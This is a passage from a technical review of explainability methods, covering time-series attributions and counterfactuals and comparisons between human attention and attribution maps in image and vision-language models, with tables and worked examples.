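The trade-off is the same as in that method, with α setting how much the label counts. A neural network gives each point a probability π of being kept. Both terms of the trade-off are too hard to compute directly, so this method replaces the first with a KL divergence between π and a preset probability r, and the second with a check of whether the model still gives the same label.

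A second network fills in the rest of the series so that the result resembles real data. For a counterfactual, the method targets a different label and penalises changes outside the kept points. The attribution shows which points support the label, and the counterfactual tests whether changing those same points would change it.

The KL penalty favours short explanations for counterfactuals, where r is 0.1. A point that is 90% likely to be kept adds 2.54 bits to the penalty, and one that is 10% likely adds none. For attributions, r is 0.5, and the printed formula doesn't favour keeping fewer points. A point adds 0.53 bits whether it is 90% or 10% likely to be kept, and only a point with a 50% chance adds none.

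Zheng and colleagues report that TimeX++'s attributions beat every rival on nine of twelve scores, using four artificial data sets for which they knew the important points. The advantage of the counterfactuals was less clear. The table shows the results for heart recordings when the researchers asked for a particular new label. The last column gives a distance that penalises large changes most.

| Method | Reached the new label | Share of the series changed | Distance from the original |
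|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100% | 100% | 0.380 |
| AB-CF | 100% | 70.1% | 0.303 |
| CONFETTI | 97.7% | 28.7% | 0.200 |
| M-CELS | 23.1% | 2.2% | 0.061 |
| TimeX++ | 84.8% | 8.4% | 0.767 |

TimeX++ changed few points but changed them a lot, and it failed in about one case in seven. *M-CELS* (2024) also starts from a saliency map, which it learns so that high values mark where a change would move the prediction away from its current class. In this test it made the smallest changes but usually failed to reach the new label. A user who wants the smallest edit that works would probably choose CONFETTI here. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that edits confined to meaningful parts of the series are less likely to be noise that fools the classifier, but the distances in the table don't measure that.

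### Other signals that a forecast is changing

*NVExplain* (2026) is closer to Raman and colleagues' method, because it also measures how quickly something changes as the observed window advances. It records the distance between the model's consecutive latent states, the lists of numbers with which the network represents its input, and uses these distances to estimate how much each past step contributes to each future step. A switch in the forecast from N(0, 1) to N(5, 1) would probably appear in the distances, since the latent state would have to change to produce it. But the state can also change in ways that don't affect the forecast, and the method needs access to the model's internals, whereas Raman and colleagues' method needs only the forecast.

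Attribution methods from computer vision are somewhat difficult to apply to time series. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) cites benchmark evidence that standard saliency methods transfer poorly to data that vary over time. One reason may be that the meaningful part of a series is often a rhythm or trend, which no single moment contains. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) therefore adapted Integrated Gradients to score other descriptions of a series, such as its frequencies. They used it to explain a model that estimates heart rate from a wearable sensor, and to score the seasonal and trend components of a forecasting model's input.

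Raman and colleagues' map could miss a rhythm for a similar reason. If a model gradually becomes more certain as it sees more cycles of a pattern, the entropy falls slowly, and squaring the slope makes every moment look unimportant, even though the total fall could be several bits.

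## Human attention and attribution maps compared, 2016 to 2026

Raman and colleagues objected to judging attribution maps by whether they look right. For images, researchers can at least quantify that judgement by recording where people look or what they mark as important, then correlating the result with a model's map. A close match could support the claim that the map is faithful to the model, that the model is a good one, or that the map helps people understand the model, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

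### Plausible and faithful

A map is *plausible* if it marks the parts of an input that a person would consider important, and *faithful* if it marks the parts that drive the model's output. A map can be both only when the model relies on the same parts a person would.

The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag didn't. Suppose one divides its photograph into five regions and ranks them by importance, with 5 as the highest:

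| Region | To a person | To the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 5 | 4 |
| Horse's legs | 4 | 3 |
| Rider | 3 | 2 |
| Meadow | 2 | 1 |
| Copyright tag | 1 | 5 |

The rank correlation between these two columns is 0. A faithful map of this classifier would therefore score 0 for resemblance to people, while a map that copied the person's ranking would score 1 but hide the tag. A researcher who chose the map that better resembled people would choose the wrong one. Guided backpropagation produces such misleading maps, since it still outlines the bird in a photograph after researchers randomise the network's weights.

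### Questions about photographs

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) compared people with networks that answer questions about photographs. People look at different places depending on the question. In a sports photograph, they look at the floor when asked what type of surface it is, and at the player and racket when asked which game is being played.

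Das and colleagues collected human attention maps without an eye tracker. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a blurred photograph with a question and rubbed the mouse over the regions they wanted to sharpen. The researchers tried three versions of this task, then asked other people to answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. These people were right 75.2% of the time when the first worker hadn't known the answer, 78.7% when the worker had, and 71.2% when the worker had known the answer and seen the sharp original. With the whole picture sharp, accuracy was 80.0%, so the maps from the second version left out little that people needed. The researchers used that version to collect maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation pairs of a question and a picture, a dataset called VQA-HAT.

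They tested networks that give a weight to each region of the picture when computing an answer. They correlated these attention weights with the human maps, first on all the validation pairs and then on only those where the human map didn't favour the middle of the picture.

| Map | All pairs | Human map not central |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
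| Model of free-viewing gaze | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Blob in the middle | 0.458 | not reported |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

On all pairs, the gaze model scored almost twice as high as either network, although it does not use the question. Centre bias explains most of this lead. The gaze model's maps had a correlation of 0.877 with a plain central blob, and the blob alone also beat both networks. After the pairs whose human maps favour the middle were removed, the gaze model dropped below both networks. Das and colleagues had expected this drop because the gaze model marks the middle. They found it promising that the trends among the networks stayed similar, although the networks' correlations also fell sharply.

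The more accurate network (62.1% against 58.9%) had a slightly higher correlation with human attention. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, and the more accurate network's word-level map had a correlation of 0.246, lower than the other network's. Attention weights are only an intermediate step in the calculation, so a low correlation doesn't show which regions determined the answer.

### Current vision-language models

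Vision-language models reply in whole sentences, and many of the words follow from grammar or from the words before them. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) therefore first identified the words that depend on the picture by comparing each word's probability given the picture with its probability given a fully blurred copy. If a word has a probability of 0.8 with the picture and 0.1 with the blurred copy, the picture provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of evidence for it. Yi and colleagues' PMI maps measure the evidence from each patch in the same way.

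In one example, the model LLaVA-1.5 named Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of a picture, but named Vincent van Gogh when it received only a blurred copy. Blurring hardly changed the probability of the later parts of Leonardo's name, because they can be predicted from its beginning. Xing and colleagues then searched for the map marking the pixels whose removal most quickly lowered the probability of the words that depended on the picture, and whose restoration most quickly raised it.

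Some of LLaVA-1.5's answers to the 300 questions in MMVP barely depended on the picture. In 25.3% of cases, blurring the picture reduced the answer's probability by less than 30%. Xing and colleagues excluded these questions because a map of where a model "looks" is meaningless if the model doesn't use the picture.

The maps of LLaVA models had a correlation of about −0.20 with Das and colleagues' human maps, so they tended slightly to mark what people ignored. Xing and colleagues also sorted 100 randomly chosen questions by whether the answer was correct and whether the map marked a sensible region. On spatial and reasoning questions, the models often answered wrongly although the map marked the right region. Cambrian, a model with several image encoders, counted well, but its maps often marked regions that made little sense to a person. These are subjective judgements on a small sample,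 but they indicate that a plausible map is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct.

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, argued that the negative correlation came from how the maps were made. Shen tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, on the open-ended questions for which Das and colleagues had collected at least three human maps. The table shows how closely six kinds of map matched the human ones, and how each did in a deletion test, which removed up to 30% of the picture's patches in the order given by the map. A lower deletion score means the model lost confidence faster. TMME combines attention weights with gradients, and GLIMPSE is Shen's refinement of it, which gives later layers more weight.

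| Map | Correlation with human maps | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| TMME, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 |
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 |
| Human map | | 0.589 |

The model was the same in every row, so a correlation with human attention depends heavily on the map method and can't by itself show whether a model uses a picture as people do. Shen's evidence doesn't fully explain Xing and colleagues' result, because the two studies used different models and possibly different questions.

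The table also contains the best evidence that plausible maps tend to be faithful. Across the six methods, the maps that more closely resembled people's also did better at deletion, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The human maps, drawn without any knowledge of the model, did better at deletion than all six. This is probably because the questions concern something visible in a particular place, and a capable model has to use that place to answer. The pattern would break down for a model that answered from a watermark, which is the case where a user most needs a map.

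GLIMPSE's correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Shen varied the method's settings, scored each variant by how closely its maps resembled the human ones, and reported the best configuration. Without the extra weight on later layers, the correlation fell to −0.167. Tuning a method this way pushes its maps towards what people expect, regardless of what the model does, although the deletion scores suggest that GLIMPSE's maps stayed faithful to the model.

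Shen accepts that an attribution map's resemblance to human attention doesn't guarantee its faithfulness to the model, and shows cases where a mismatch was harmless. In one, people were asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed. They marked the player, while GLIMPSE marked the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered that it was clay, probably from better evidence than the player provides.

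Centre bias still complicates these comparisons. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the attention of four specially trained models and two large ones, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, with human fixations. A central blob predicted gaze well and resembled the best of the four trained models, but all four still matched gaze after the researchers allowed for the blob. Molmo's maps most resembled an edge detector's, correlating at 0.46 with a measure of edge strength.

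Researchers can also ask a model to list the places in a picture that it would examine. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), ten people viewed each picture freely and ten searched it for a target, while vision-language models received similar instructions. On pictures that contained the target, the locations Qwen listed for free viewing had an average correlation of 0.48 with people's free-viewing fixations and 0.35 with their search fixations, so they reflected the task as well as the picture. However, a model could list the places where people look without using those places to answer a question.

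### More accurate and less human

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, asked whether better classifiers resemble people more. Their human maps came from ClickMe, a game that had produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. In the game, a player marks parts of a photograph and a neural network tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. They compared these maps with plain gradient maps from 84 networks and divided each correlation by 0.66, the correlation between one half of the players and the other. A score of 100% therefore means a network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

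DenseNet121 had the highest score, 38%, which is a raw correlation of about 0.25, close to what Das and colleagues had measured for question answering. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, resemblance to the human maps fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than the average of all the human maps, which is brightest in the middle and the same for every picture.

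Part of the fall could come from the maps, because gradients may describe newer networks less well. In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, gradient maps located objects less reliably on a standard vision transformer than on the older ResNet-50. The choice of map matters for other designs too. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies the ClickMe comparison to classifiers built on a pretrained image-compressing network. It measures importance on the compressed images so that gradients through that network don't dominate the map.

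Fel and colleagues ran a second test that didn't use maps of the networks. They recruited 199 people online and showed them pictures that revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels, with noise everywhere else. People had 550 milliseconds to view each picture and press a button for "animal" or "not an animal". The researchers measured how quickly accuracy rose for people and networks as more of these pixels were shown. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy again tended to be less like people, and the most human-like was BagNet33.

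*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks, 111 of which matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several labels per picture. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered to fool it matched the human ClickMe maps best, capturing about half of their variance. More accurate networks scored much lower. Some of them used background textures, and vision transformers often relied on watermarks, as the horse classifier did with its copyright tag. The networks' ability to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex also rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, then declined.

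So a classifier's close resemblance to people may be a sign that it is right for reasons that will hold up elsewhere, though it isn't a sign of accuracy. Fel and colleagues suggest that the decline may have occurred because the newest networks see better than people or because they exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. They call the two explanations equally likely because ImageNet's labels contain too many errors to settle the question.

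Evidence from altered pictures is mixed. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, on average, a model's similarity to human vision correlates only weakly with its resistance to pictures altered to fool it, although some measures of similarity are strong indicators of resistance. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), researchers distorted pictures by varying amounts. One person's mistakes predicted another person's better than any model's did, and people's accuracy varied less across the types of distortion than the models' did. People seem to share visual features that the models don't use, so resemblance to human vision is desirable for anyone who wants a model to make mistakes that people can anticipate.

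### Training for resemblance

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to resemble people, using a *neural harmonizer* that adds a penalty to ordinary ImageNet training. For each picture with a ClickMe map, the harmonizer calculates the network's gradient map, blurs and shrinks both maps to several sizes, and standardises each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then sets negative values to zero and penalises the remaining differences at every size. Pictures without a human map contribute only to the classification loss.

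After this training, a vision transformer's resemblance to people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Two other networks improved similarly, and a fourth became much more human-like with almost no gain in accuracy. Resemblance and accuracy therefore don't have to conflict, even though resemblance had fallen as accuracy rose in ordinary training.

The rise in resemblance is unsurprising because the training directly rewarded it. The penalty also acts on gradients, which are zero where a score has levelled off, so a network could still rely on the meadow around a horse without being penalized.

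The timed test is better evidence that the network itself changed. The harmonised transformer's accuracy rose with the share of revealed pixels much as people's did, although its training did not penalise a mismatch between the two accuracy curves. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonised networks also became better at predicting the responses of monkeys' neurons. A deletion test that covered backgrounds would check more directly whether the networks had stopped relying on them.

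The benefits of making models resemble people depend on the kind of resemblance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which matching models to people's judgements of which pictures are similar improved image retrieval but could hurt classification. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) trains a vision-language model using eye movements recorded while people solved visual problems. The model writes its reasoning in steps, each pairing a sentence with a location in the picture, and is trained to produce correct answers and locations that match the human fixations. The fixations are available only during training.

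This approach carries a risk that the harmonizer mostly avoids. A model can learn to print the locations that people would look at while basing its answer on other parts of the image, and readers would then trust its reasoning more than they should. Training a model to match human attention is useful when it changes which evidence the model depends on, but it makes errors harder to notice when it changes only the explanation. Researchers can tell which has happened by covering the stated locations and checking whether the answer changes.

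### What people conclude from a map

The design of an attribution map affects what people see in it. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* tested this with 90 people, 49 recruited online and 41 college students. A third saw Grad-CAM maps as continuous heatmaps, a third as contour lines and a third as binary masks, which show only the regions above a threshold. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw one map in nine versions with different display settings, such as the mask's threshold, and selected every version that captured the object well. The researchers deliberately chose maps that matched the object imperfectly.

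The overlap score measured how well a map matched the object, as the area they shared divided by the area that either covered. When the match was poor, the type of display made little difference to how many versions people accepted. Each rise of 0.1 in the score added about 0.85 accepted versions for contours and 0.80 for heatmaps, but only 0.44 for masks. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six versions shown as heatmaps and another accepted three shown as masks. People who saw heatmaps or contours could apparently discount the fainter regions.

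Participants were also more lenient with maps that covered too much than with maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled beyond the object and 2.41 when it covered only part of the object, even though the instructions asked that the salient regions be largely limited to the object. If an object fills 10% of a picture, a map that covers half the picture, including the whole object, has an overlap score of 0.2. A map that covers only a fifth of the object has the same score, but people would tend to accept the larger map more often. This leniency is a problem when a classifier relies on the background, because a faithful map may cover both a dog and the grass around it, and the viewer may notice only that it covers the dog.

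Several expected effects did not appear. The number of versions people accepted did not differ significantly between contours and heatmaps, though contours took more mental effort. The type of display did not interact with either the complexity of the object's shape or the map's entropy, which measures the spread of its values. Maps with higher entropy did get fewer positive responses overall, especially when they covered too much.

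The researchers used the responses to build a tool that predicts which display settings people will accept for a given map. They intended it to help designers anticipate viewers' reactions, but a designer could also use it to find the setting that makes a poor match look good.

Participants in this study judged whether a map matched an object, not what the classifier would answer. The researchers suggest that people often infer the second from the first, so if the map covers the beagle, they expect the model to output "beagle". That inference can fail. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 beagle photographs correctly and calls the other 20 "grass". If a method's map is always bright on the dog, viewers will predict "beagle" every time and be right 80 times, as they would without a map. The map has no mutual information with the classifier's answer. If a faithful method's map is bright on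 the grass in 15 of the 20 errors and on the dog otherwise, viewers can be right 95 times. This map removes 0.45 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the answer, although it looks worse on 15 of the pictures.

Other researchers have tested prediction more directly, and these tests measure understanding in a way that judgements of resemblance can't. In the HIVE study, participants saw a picture with several explanations and tried to identify the model's output without knowing the true label. Nguyen and colleagues showed people a picture, a prediction and a heatmap, and asked whether the prediction was correct.

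The results so far are modest. In Chen and colleagues' study of film reviews, people guessed the classifier's label about as well from ten selected words as from the whole text. Fel considered two explanations for why attribution maps had helped users so little in complex cases. One is that networks use pictures too differently from people for any map to make sense to a viewer, which is a reason to train networks to use pictures more as people do. The other is that a map shows where the important evidence is but not what it is. For example, a map that is bright on a beagle's head doesn't show whether the network used the shape of the ears or the texture of the fur. Fel's method CRAFT therefore extracts the recurring visual concepts that a network uses and estimates how much each one matters.
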